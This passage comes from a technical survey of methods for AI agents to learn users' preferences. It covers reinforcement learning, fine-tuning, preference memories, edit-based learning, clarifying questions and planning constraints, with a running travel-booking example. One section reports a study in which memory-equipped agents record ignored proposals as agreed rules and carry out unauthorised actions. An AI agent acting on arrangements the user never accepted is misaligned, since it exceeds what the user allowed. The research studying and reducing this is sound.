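Here *F* is 1 if the plan has the right format and 0 otherwise, *C* is the score on the common rules, and *U* is the score on the user's preferences. *P* is −1 if any tool or memory call returned an error and 0 otherwise. *F* multiplies *C* and *U*, so a plan in the wrong format scores zero for its content.

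They trained the agent with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times.
2. The reward function scores each attempt.
3. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and that of the others less likely. A limit on the size of each update and a KL penalty keep the policy from changing too fast.

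Training skips the text that came from tools, because the agent didn't write it. Suppose that *C* and *U* run from 0 to 1 and the agent makes four attempts:

| Attempt | P | F | C | U | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the user fairly well | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.48 |
| Ignores the user's preferences | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Best plan, but one tool call failed | −1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.49 |
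| Wrong format | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | −1.23 |

The attempt that ignores the user becomes slightly more likely, because its reward is above the group's average. The best plan becomes less likely because one of its calls failed. If all four attempts earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the task.

The comparison also becomes unfair if a group mixes users who score on different scales. If Ana gives plans between 2 and 4 points and another user gives between 7 and 9, even Ana's favourite plan counts as a failure because it falls below the shared average of 5.5. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores general quality separately from personal preference, and adjusts the personal part using a running record of each user's past rewards.

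### What the training achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and compared it with untrained models that had the same behaviour records. These are the results on the 800 hard test tasks:

| Agent | Common rules met | Preferences met | Plans meeting all preferences | Plans meeting every constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 33.5% | 22.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
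| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 31.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, supervised | 55.2% | 33.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, B2T-Agent | 59.4% | 41.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement on the common rules, which are the same in every example. It also raised the share of preferences met by 12 percentage points, and reinforcement learning added only 8 more, so Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that supervised fine-tuning fails to adapt to individual users is a little too strong. But the supervised model almost never met all of a user's preferences in one plan, which is what the user would notice.

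The best agent failed 95% of the hard tasks. An agent that met each of four preferences with a probability of 0.41, independently of the others, would meet all four 3% of the time. The constraints are also strict, so a plan fails if it schedules hotel check-in at 17:30 instead of after 18:00. A language-model judge that allowed small deviations like this passed 74.3% of the trained 14B model's hard plans and 28.2% of GPT-4.1's.

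On the medium tasks, GPT-4.1's reported overall pass rate (7.0%) is higher than the trained model's (6.2%), but the 7.0% figure cannot be right, since only 3.0% of GPT-4.1's plans passed all the common rules.

Cheng and colleagues tested how much the behaviour record helped by removing it from the smaller, 8B version of their agent and letting the agent ask a simulated user for feedback instead. Without the record or any feedback, the agent almost never met every constraint. To do as well as it had with the record, it needed about two rounds of clarification on easy tasks, three on medium ones and five on hard ones. The comparison may overstate the record's value, because the agent had learned to plan with one.

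The records are also tidier than real ones. The simulated users sometimes clicked on things they didn't want, but everything they saved or booked matched their profile. Ana's bookings, by contrast, include a dawn flight she took only to save €150, and might include hotels her employer chose. The records label hotels by class and restaurants by cuisine, and the search tools accept the same labels as filters, so an agent can infer much of what a user prefers by counting labels among the bookings.

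The 8B agent also outperformed GPT-4.1 on TravelPlanner, an older test in which users state their requirements. It met every constraint in 9.0% of tasks, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4.1. This suggests that the agent had learned something general about planning, but not that it can infer unstated preferences in other settings. The untrained models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show how much training would improve on the models of late 2026.

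### Better examples can matter more than the training method

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, or better, when the training data are suitable, despite the popular slogan that supervised fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces the slogan to experiments by Chu and colleagues on synthetic tasks, and notes that the evidence for it comes from widely varying conditions.

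In *Can Personal Requirements Become Supervision for Planning?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) test personal planning with Noura, a system that writes seven-day diets for people with several chronic conditions, using their health data and records of what they ate. Most of the requirements are clinical rules, but a plan must also keep enough of the person's usual foods, which the planner must identify from the records. A program adjusts the portions, checks the whole week and sends the errors back to the model for revision.

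With this program's help, Qwen3-14B produced acceptable plans for 24.0% of 4,993 people before any fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning on its own corrected attempts raised this to 41.0%, and adding DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, raised it to 50.6%. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 72.5% when the examples also included corrected plans from GPT-6 Luna, a stronger OpenAI model. In a separate test on 300 people, the model fine-tuned with Luna's plans passed 62.3% of the time, compared with 50.0% for a model trained on its own attempts with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO.

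The corrections seem to matter as much as the stronger model. Qwen3-14B passed 21.3% of the time when Wu and colleagues trained it on Luna's first drafts, and 68.7% when they trained it on Luna's corrected plans and revisions from the same attempts. The second training set also had more than twice as many examples, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

GRPO improved the part of the task that depended most on the individual. The share of calories from familiar foods or close substitutes rose from 63.0% to 75.4%. At the same time, a standard measure of diet quality fell from 74.0 to 68.9, because the reward didn't include it. If the reward measured only a trip's familiarity, a travel-planning agent trained this way could learn to repeat Ana's favourite hotels and book worse trips.

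### Training a model to ask

Ana's record may not contain the preference that a task depends on. In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask when a preference is missing. ADAPT is a text-based simulation of a house in which an agent prepares breakfast for one of 16 simulated users. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as oat milk or cereal before milk, and five or six apply to a typical task. At each step the agent can act, ask the user a question or finish. A program then checks which preferences the result satisfies.

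Their training method, Reflection-DPO, uses two copies of a language model. The teacher can see the user's preferences, and the student cannot.

1. The student prepares breakfast, and the teacher indicates at each step what it would have done instead.
2. Where they disagree, the student sees both actions and proposes a question that might have led it to the teacher's action. If the teacher added almonds to the cereal, the student might propose asking about toppings.
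3. The method measures how much the question helps, as P(teacher's action | question, history) − P(teacher's action | history), using the student's own probabilities.
4. If the gain is large enough, the question becomes the preferred action for that step. Otherwise the teacher's action does, unless the student finds it too improbable, in which case the method discards the example. When the student already finds the teacher's action more probable than its own, the method uses that action without a question.
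5. DPO trains the student to choose the preferred action over its original one.

Patel and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and about 5,000 training examples from 12 of the users. The results for the users it had not trained on were:

| Agent | Preferences met | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Trained to follow the teacher, without questions | 16.5% | 0.9 |
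| Trained on questions and actions, supervised | 34.9% | 2.9 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, which knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Training the student to imitate the teacher without the questions made it perform much worse than no training at all. The teacher never asks because it already knows the answers, so the student learned to act without asking even though it didn't know them. The same could happen to a booking agent that learns from Ana's long-standing assistant, who never has to ask about early flights.

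Reflection-DPO asked about seven more questions per task than the untrained model and met 8.6 percentage points more preferences. It also asked more when more preferences applied. Ten questions is a lot for one breakfast task, and the training did not discourage unnecessary ones. Better questions alone would not satisfy every preference, because even the teacher missed about a third of them. For example, it sometimes fetched butter and toasted bread but did not butter the toast.

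The trained model did almost equally well with the 12 users from its training (44.1%) and with new ones. Patel and colleagues explain that the training examples contain no information about who the user is. The model therefore learned how to find out what someone wants, and it has to do this again for each person.

### Training on an ideal reasoner's guesses

An agent can also learn how to infer preferences from a user's choices. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple flight task. In each of five rounds, the agent recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, stops and price. There are only 624 possible simulated users, so a program can apply Bayes' theorem exactly and keep a probability for each. After five rounds, this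 program picked the right flight 81% of the time. Llama 3 70B, the best model not trained for the task, managed 58%, and most models barely improved after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that models without this training often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models in two ways. One version of each learned from an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted. The other learned from the ideal reasoner, including its wrong guesses. These are the final-round results for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. It trained only on flights:

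| Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Ideal reasoner's guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |

A model learns more from the ideal reasoner's guesses, even when they are wrong, than from the right answers. Before Ana has made any choice, the right answer for her may be the 10:00 flight, while for another traveller it is the dawn flight. The model has the same information in both cases, so the right answers seem partly random. The ideal reasoner makes the same guess whenever the evidence is the same, which gives the model a consistent pattern to learn.

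In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) extracted an estimate of the user's preferences from the internal activations of both trained versions of Gemma. They then used an explicit formula to calculate the best flight from that estimate. This raised agreement with the ideal reasoner from 69% to 78% for the version trained on correct answers, but only from 84% to 86% for the other version. The version trained on correct answers had therefore learned more about the user than it used in its recommendations.

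The skill carried over to hotels and real products, though models trained directly on shopping did better with products. It also carried over to 500 human participants, but all the models were less accurate with people than with simulated users because people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences. Untrained models did well with people from the start, since many people want cheap flights, but they did not improve as they saw more choices. The models trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses did improve, and they predicted people's choices better than the ideal reasoner itself. Every task was a choice from a short list, so the results do not show that the skill carries over to a long plan with searches and bookings.

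### When is it worth changing the weights?

These projects all used thousands of examples from many users to teach a model a general skill, then supplied the individual's history or answers at the time of the task, rather than training a model for one person. This can produce very personal plans. Noura's trained model wrote acceptable diets for 187 of the 300 people in the smaller test, and when Wu and colleagues checked each of those diets against the other people in the test, only 25 of 55,913 combinations passed. Ana's thirty flights are far fewer than the 5,000 examples behind Reflection-DPO or the 6,240 behind the Bayesian models, so training a model on her bookings alone looks unpromising.

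The amount of computation needed depends mainly on the method. Qiu and colleagues trained each model in about an hour on four H100 graphics processors. Reinforcement learning takes more computation because the agent has to attempt each task several times. The shopping and film agent in *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) first learned the right format from 2,000 demonstrations. It then went through 400 updates, each using 64 prompts with eight attempts per prompt, for 204,800 attempts in total.

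Starting with demonstrations is usually sensible, because reinforcement learning can stall if none of the early attempts succeed. In *Vela* (2026), a model trained on user behaviour scored 66.2 after reinforcement learning. The same model scored 58.5 when it went through reinforcement learning without first training on user behaviour, which was lower than the first model's score before reinforcement learning.

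Training may not be the best way to improve a strong model. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol produced at most 12 acceptable diets out of 150 when it had explicit rules, more time to reason or optional tools. It produced 136 with a program that corrected portions and sent errors back, without any change to its weights. Training makes more sense for a small model that has to run cheaply or on a hospital's own computers. It also helps with habits such as asking questions, which a checking program can't supply.

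Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing skills. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on one skill, such as following instructions or arithmetic, and tested them on others. Supervised fine-tuning caused considerable forgetting, while reinforcement learning caused almost none. Reinforcement learning protected the models because they learned from text they had just written themselves. Removing its KL penalty made little difference in most cases, and supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote fresh examples before each pass through the data. Patel and colleagues credit DPO's KL constraint with preventing forgetting in their kitchen agent, and they could still be right about that agent because Chen and colleagues did not test DPO.

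The damage in Noura was modest and uneven. Accuracy on medical and general questions fell by at most 1.1 percentage points, while scores on an instruction-following test changed by between −5.7 and +4.4. Getting worse at following instructions would matter to Ana, because her €300 cap is an instruction.

A wrong lesson is hard to remove from a model's weights. If a booking agent has learned from thousands of parents that nobody flies before 8:00, no single number in the model holds that rule. Tsvilodub and colleagues met a similar problem when they tried to change a model's estimate of a user's preferences during a conversation. Editing one layer at one position in the text had no effect, and they had to alter eight layers across 33 positions. They edited temporary activations rather than weights, but the result suggests that such knowledge is spread out. Developers can keep the results of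 fine-tuning in a separate set of added weights and remove the whole set, but that removes the useful lessons too. To correct only the mistake, they have to change the examples or the reward and train again. Ana could fix a wrong entry in a written record of her preferences by deleting a line.

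## How can an agent learn a user's preferences during use, without retraining?

An agent can keep what it learns about Ana in a preference memory, a stored record about one user that the agent reads before acting. The model's weights stay the same, so a single model can serve many users, and a note the agent writes today can change its next booking. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, organise this kind of learning as a loop, which they call PAHF:

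1. Read. The agent searches Ana's notes for anything relevant to her request.
2. Ask if necessary. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks her and saves the answer.
3. Act. The agent chooses using the request, the options it can see, the notes and any answer.
4. Receive a correction. If the result is wrong, Ana says so.
5. Rewrite. The agent changes the note that misled it, or adds a new one.

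Each note in PAHF is a short text with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The agent retrieves the notes whose embeddings are closest to the current request's embedding. When Ana answers or corrects the agent, a language model decides whether her message contains anything worth keeping ("thank you" does not) and, if so, condenses it into a note. If a similar note already exists, the model merges the two. For example, "prefers departures after 8:00" could become "prefers departures after 8:00, except when visiting her parents".

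Several open-source personal agents keep memories of their users. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Hermes-Agent and OpenJarvis. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another, nanobot, which condenses older conversation into a file called MEMORY.md and reads the whole file before it replies. Developers can also connect an agent to a separate memory system, such as Mem0 or MemOS.

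### Learning from edits

Ana may never tell the agent what was wrong with a draft. She may simply change it, as people do with emails and reports. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a framework called PRELUDE around such changes. In each round *t*, the agent receives a context, such as a document to summarise, and writes a draft yₜ, which the user edits into y′ₜ. The cost of the round is

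cₜ = Δ(yₜ, y′ₜ)

where Δ is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. The agent's aim is to keep the total cost over all rounds low, so a useful memory is one that leaves the user with less to edit later.

After a user edits a document, the CIPHER algorithm uses a language model to infer a preference that would explain the change, such as "prefers bullet points", and stores this description with the context. For a new document, the agent finds the most similar earlier contexts, merges their descriptions and adds the result to its prompt. If the user then changes almost nothing, CIPHER stores the merged description for the new context too. It doesn't prompt the model to explain the lack of edits, because the model would infer that the user has no preferences.

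Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing a user whose preferences depended on the type of document. The user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages, for example, and questions and answers for film reviews. These are the total numbers of tokens the user had to change:

| Agent | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
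| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Knows the true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. When the agent used a single description for all documents, it did worse on summaries than it did with no learning. A booking agent could make the same mistake if it applied what it learned from Ana's business trips to her holidays. In one test, three people edited summaries according to preferences they had been given. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from an agent that knew the preferences.

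Edit distance is a rough measure of how well an agent understands someone. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) found that edit distance correlated only weakly with PRELUDE's measure of how accurately the agent inferred preferences. Two drafts that follow the same preferences can differ in many words. In a travel plan, replacing a dawn flight changes one line, but it may matter more to Ana than a new paragraph about the hotel.

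PREDICT, their own method, compares the agent's attempt at a task with the user's version. A language model revises the inferred preferences to explain the differences, and the agent tries again with the new ones, up to three times. PREDICT also splits preferences into components and checks each one against the user's past trajectories. Suppose the agent infers that Ana wants "late departures with one particular airline". A language model scores each component against her earlier bookings, from −2 if a booking strongly contradicts it to +2 if the booking strongly confirms it:

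| Component | Scores on four bookings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Late departures | 2, 2, 1, −2 | 0.75 |
| That airline | 1, −2, −1, 1 | −0.25 |

PREDICT removes a component if its average is below 0.25 after at least two checks. The agent would drop the airline component and keep the late-departure component, despite Ana's one dawn flight.

PREDICT scored 41 points higher than CIPHER on writing tasks, on a scale where 0 is an agent that knows none of the user's preferences and 100 is one that knows the true ones. A stripped-down version that works like CIPHER but uses PREDICT's prompts scored about 31 points higher than CIPHER, so most of the improvement probably came from the prompts. Splitting preferences into components had no clear effect on writing quality, although it made results more consistent. Checking those components against past examples added 1.6 to 7 points, depending on the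 task. The full method used about six times as many tokens as the stripped-down one.

### Questions for missing notes, corrections for outdated ones

An agent with a preference memory can make mistakes because it has no note of a relevant preference, or because its note is outdated. Notes become outdated through preference drift, a change over time in what the user wants. Liang and colleagues argue that asking questions before acting solves the problem of missing notes, and that corrections afterwards solve the problem of outdated ones.

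In their formal set-up, the user has preferences M*ₜ at interaction *t*, which the agent cannot see. The agent has a memory M̂ₜ, which may be incomplete or wrong. The loss Lₜ is 1 if the agent's action differs from the best one under M*ₜ, and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to minimise the sum of Lₜ over *T* interactions. The user's preferences change at most *K* times. A fraction γ of the interactions are ambiguous, meaning that even the best guess the agent could make from what it knows has at least a fixed probability of being wrong.

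An agent that never asks questions will keep making mistakes on ambiguous interactions, in proportion to γT. If it first asks *k* questions with *m* possible answers each, and every answer divides the probability of a wrong choice by at least *m*, that probability falls to at most 1/mᵏ.

Questions don't help if the agent sees no reason to ask. Suppose Ana's preference changes once in 100 bookings, with an equal chance at each booking, and she never corrects the agent. At the 30th booking, an agent that follows its old note has a 30% chance of being wrong, because her preference may already have changed. At the 50th, any choice has a 50% chance of being wrong, and after that the agent does better to assume she has changed. Even if it knew from the start what she would change to, it would make at least 25 mistakes on average over the 100 bookings. If she corrects its first mistake, and the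 correction reveals the right choice, the agent updates the note and makes no more mistakes.

With both kinds of feedback, the expected number of mistakes is at most

K + γT / mᵏ

Take 100 bookings, two changes of preference, 30% ambiguous requests and yes-or-no questions:

| Questions per ambiguous booking | Questions in total | Bound on expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 30 | 17 |
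| 3 | 90 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 210 | 2.2 |

Liang and colleagues point out that the second term becomes negligible with about log T questions per ambiguous interaction, which is seven here. But going from three questions to seven would prevent fewer than four mistakes and add 120 interruptions.

The bound assumes that answers are always true and that each correction identifies the right action. If Ana only says "not that one" when three flights remain, the agent still has to choose between the other two. The argument that corrections are necessary also assumes that the agent never suspects a preference has changed. An agent that records the date of each note could ask Ana to confirm the old ones and so detect some changes before it makes a mistake.

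### What happens when users change their minds

To test the loop, Liang and colleagues simulated users in two settings. In the household setting, a robot fetches and puts away things for 40 users whose preferences depend on the situation. For example, one user usually drinks black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy. In the shopping setting, an agent chooses one of three products, or none, for each of 20 users. A product is acceptable only if all its features are, and many of the wrong products have only one unacceptable feature.

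The test had four phases:

1. The agent starts with an empty memory and learns from feedback.
2. It handles new requests from the same users without any feedback.
3. The requests from the first phase return, but the users' preferences have changed. The agent gets feedback again.
4. It handles another set of new requests without feedback, now under the changed preferences.

The agents used GPT-4o and could ask at most one question per ambiguous task, so the experiment does not test the tightest version of the bound. These are the success rates in the two phases without feedback:

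| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household setting, after the user's preferences changed, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than an agent with no memory. Its notes seemed to answer every request, so it rarely asked and kept following them. The agent with no memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8%, which suggests that the new preferences were closer to the model's defaults. This may have made the outdated notes look especially harmful. In the shopping setting, questions alone still raised success to 56.0%, so outdated notes are not always worse than none.

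In the household results after the change, adding questions to corrections had almost no benefit. The difference was half a percentage point, less than the reported uncertainty. Questions helped mainly earlier, during learning, when the agent that could ask made fewer mistakes on its first attempts. This would matter to Ana, who would have to take a dawn flight before she could correct the mistake.

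Real preference drift is likely to be harder to handle than the household test, in which users' preferences were systematically reversed between two phases and users gave consistent feedback. If Ana rejects a 10:00 flight, she may have changed her mind about early starts, or she may have to be in Lisbon by noon this once. Liang and colleagues give the example of a user who likes Coke but wants tea when sleepy. The agent has to store when the new preference applies, or it will replace one wrong rule with another. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that their system does not handle mistaken or contradictory feedback.

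### When is a question worth the interruption?

PAHF's bound counts mistakes but does not penalize questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offers a theory that can weigh mistakes against questions. It models a human and a robot as two players with the same reward function, whose parameters θ only the human knows. A robot that watches Ana make coffee every morning should not try to get coffee for itself, because it earns a reward only when she benefits. It therefore has a reason to learn θ, and to ask about it, without a separate reward for doing so. The human also has a reason to teach the robot.

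In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, making two staples is worth 1.02 and making one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of both, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 from the robot's work. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people don't do this, because it treats each demonstration as an attempt to do the task as well as possible.

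Asking the user a question involves a similar trade-off. Suppose Ana can fly at 6:00 for €150 or at 10:00 for €200, and the agent thinks it equally likely that she would pay nothing or €100 to avoid the early start. Whichever flight it books, there is a 50% chance that she ends up €50 worse off, so an accurate answer is worth €25 on average. The agent should ask if she would pay less than €25 to avoid the interruption. Once it is 95% sure that she would pay €100 to avoid the early start, the answer is worth only €2.50. Answers are worth more if the agent stores them in a preference memory, because it can use them again on later trips.

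The theory treats θ as fixed, so it doesn't account for preferences that change over time. Exact solutions also take a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced that computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. A designer still has to estimate how much Ana minds an interruption.

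Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, built a planner that decides when to stop asking by comparing plans. It puts groceries into a fridge. From two demonstrations, a language model proposes five preferences that would explain them, and the planner makes a plan for each. The disadvantage of a plan under one of these preferences is how far it scores below the best available plan. The robot stops asking once it has a plan ξ for which

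Σ P(θᵢ) · disadvantage(ξ, θᵢ) ≤ 0.07

where the sum runs over the candidate preferences θᵢ. Suppose one candidate puts fruit on the top shelf and another puts both fruit and vegetables there. If the user has bought only apples, both lead to the same plan, so the robot has no reason to ask which is right. Otherwise it picks the most informative of 20 yes-or-no questions written by a language model, using the same measure of information as Bıyık.

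In 100 simulated cases, APRICOT identified a suitable preference 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. A language model that controlled the whole conversation reached 39% and asked more than three times as many questions. Without questions, accuracy was 35%. The method assumes that one of its candidate preferences is right, and if none is, asking questions cannot correct the error.

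APRICOT also checks whether the groceries fit. A geometric model of the fridge detects collisions, and the language model then revises the plan. In one trial, the first plan put a pineapple and a red pepper on a bottom shelf that couldn't hold both, so the planner moved the pepper to the top shelf. In the hardest tests with a real robot, 96% of objects had a place without collisions and 89% had a place that matched the inferred preference. The 89% does not measure how often users would have been satisfied, because the inferred preference could be wrong. Wang and colleagues say their planner cannot guarantee that it will satisfy hard constraints.

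Sometimes the agent can look up the answer instead of asking. In *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model estimates the gap between a user's literal question and what they probably need, and the agent can make more look-ups when the gap is larger. For example, when a user asks where a colleague is, the agent also checks whether she is free. In a simulated town, this slightly improved how well answers covered unstated needs, but the estimated gap poorly predicted how useful a look-up would be. An agent that used such an estimate to decide when to interrupt Ana could ask at the wrong times.

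People also differ in how much they want an agent to ask. *Why Bother Me Again?* tests whether agents can learn this from four simulated users over 99 sessions representing four months. Each user has 14 preferences about the interaction itself, such as whether the agent should confirm before acting, and these can differ between work and personal life. The users reveal them mostly by reacting to what the agent does. Without memory, agents chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, barely better than chance (45.2%). With nanobot's memory file, they reached 59.2%, while three systems that search for relevant records stayed at about 50%.

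The agents almost always chose correctly when the experimenters told them the preference, so their errors came mostly from the memory systems. For example, one user had objected to a reminder that the agent sent unprompted. All the memory systems had stored the objection, but the search-based ones looked for records similar to the new message and did not find it. Even the best system had difficulty with changing preferences. With the memory file, agents chose correctly both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% without any memory.

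### When a suggestion becomes a preference

Suppose the agent offers to book the cheapest flight from now on, and Ana ignores the offer and asks about hotels. If the agent then writes "Ana wants the cheapest flight" in its memory, it may book her next trip on a flight that leaves at dawn. Chen and colleagues tested for this kind of mistake with 160 scenarios. In one, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without consulting the user. The user accepts in one version of the conversation and changes the subject in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the offer, and ask the user if they changed the subject.

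An agent received credit only if it handled both versions in a pair correctly. Across four memory systems and four language models, the best combination did so for 23% of the pairs. Hermes-Agent and OpenJarvis scored between 6% and 21%, depending on the model. One reason is that they recorded 86 to 100% of the ignored proposals they kept as confirmed information or facts about the user. Turning on the memory also made the agents carry out ignored proposals 4 to 14 percentage points more often.

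Agents can also fail after the writing step, by not using evidence they have. When agents had the complete conversations, the evidence about acceptance was available for 71% of their errors. An explicit label helped much more than reasoning did. With only the text of the proposals, DeepSeek-Flash handled 4% of pairs correctly without reasoning and 7% with it. When the experimenters added whether the user had accepted each proposal, it handled 43% correctly without reasoning and 73% with it.

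Chen and colleagues' remedy, the Grounding Layer, keeps a separate list of arrangements. Each entry records who proposed the arrangement, whether the user accepted it, when it applies and which part of the conversation supports it. The agent checks the list before any consequential action, and can reread the original conversation if an entry may be missing. With one memory system, the Grounding Layer reduced the rate of unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek-Flash and from 44% to 8% for Qwen3.8-Flash.

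CIPHER has a related weakness, because it stores its own description of the user's preferences again whenever the user leaves a draft almost unchanged. Ana may have accepted the draft because it was right or because she was in a hurry. PREDICT's check against past examples could remove some false descriptions stored this way, but only if her earlier behaviour contradicts them.

The conversations in Chen and colleagues' main test are synthetic and make clear whether the user agreed, which real conversations often leave unclear. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, users accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and did not take up another 24.3%. Agents responded to these two situations in much the same way. If Ana answers the offer of cheap flights with "fine, now find me a hotel", she may have agreed to a permanent rule or just want to move on,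 so the agent should ask before it books a dawn flight based on that reply.

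## In what form should a learned preference be kept?

A preference memory usually holds sentences, but an agent can record what it has learned about Ana in other forms. The form determines which planners can use the preference, whether Ana can spot a mistake in it, and whether it still helps when she books a train instead of a flight.

Suppose the agent has concluded from four bookings that Ana would pay about €100 to avoid leaving before 8:00. It could keep this in at least five ways:

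- A weight in a reward function: r(ξ) = −price(ξ) − 100 · early(ξ).
- A soft constraint in a planning language: `(preference no-dawn (always (not (on-dawn-flight ana))))`, with a penalty of 100 for violating it.
- A probability over ways of breaking down a task: to book a flight, choose a later one with probability 0.75 and a dawn one with probability 0.25.
- A sentence in memory: "Ana prefers departures after 8:00."
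- A change in model weights: after fine-tuning on her bookings, a language model is more likely to write plans with later flights.

These versions contain different information. If the later flight costs €70 more, the reward function and the soft constraint both favour it. The sentence isn't enough to determine which flight to choose, because it omits how much the preference is worth. The probability isn't enough either, because it describes how often Ana chose later flights at the prices she faced.

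| Form | Can a planner use it? | Can Ana check it? | Does it carry over to new tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weight | Yes, directly | Yes, if the weight has a name and a unit, but not inside a neural reward model | To new prices, but only where the same features apply |
| Soft constraint | Yes, with a formal model of the task | Yes, with help reading the notation | To tasks whose models define the same conditions |
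| Task probabilities | Yes, by ranking plans | Only partly, because learned subtasks have no meaningful names | To new combinations of familiar steps |
| Sentence | A language model can, but may not follow it | Yes | Often, and to other language models too |
| Model weights | Yes, without looking anything up | No | Unpredictably, and not to a replacement model |

### Soft constraints in a planning language

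A classical planner needs a formal description of the possible actions, the initial state and the goal. Most such planners take this description in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extended PDDL so that people could also describe what would make one valid plan better than another. They can express these preferences as soft constraints, which a plan may violate if satisfying them would take too many resources or conflict with something else.

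Leaving out the deadline, Ana's request and her preference could look like this:

```
(:goal (and (at ana lisbon)
            (<= (total-price) 300)))
(:constraints
  (preference no-dawn
    (always (not (on-dawn-flight ana)))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-price)
     (* 100 (is-violated no-dawn))))
```

The term `is-violated` is 0 if the plan respects the preference and 1 if it doesn't, so the last part ranks plans exactly as the reward function does. But here the €300 cap is in the goal, so a planner cannot exceed it to avoid a dawn flight, however large the penalty for that flight.

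PDDL3 can also describe conditions on the order of events. The expression `(sometime-before (paid hotel) (confirmed flight))` requires the flight to be confirmed before the agent pays for the hotel. Placing it inside a `preference` makes it a soft constraint. The way a preference is written can affect how many violations are counted. If both flights of a return trip leave at dawn, one preference covering the whole trip is violated once, while separate preferences for each flight give two violations. The original version of PDDL3 also has no degrees of violation, so a 7:50 departure is as bad as one at 5:00 unless somebody writes separate preferences for them.

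A planner can handle soft constraints without special support. For a preference about the final state, a program can give the planner a choice of two artificial actions at the end of the plan. One has zero cost but is available only if the plan satisfied the preference, and the other has a cost equal to the penalty. A planner that minimises cost then takes the preference into account automatically. *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) extended this kind of translation to conditions on the whole trajectory. Somebody still has to write a formal model of the task, which is easier for a fixed set of kitchen actions than for every website that sells flights.

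### Learning which constraints a user has

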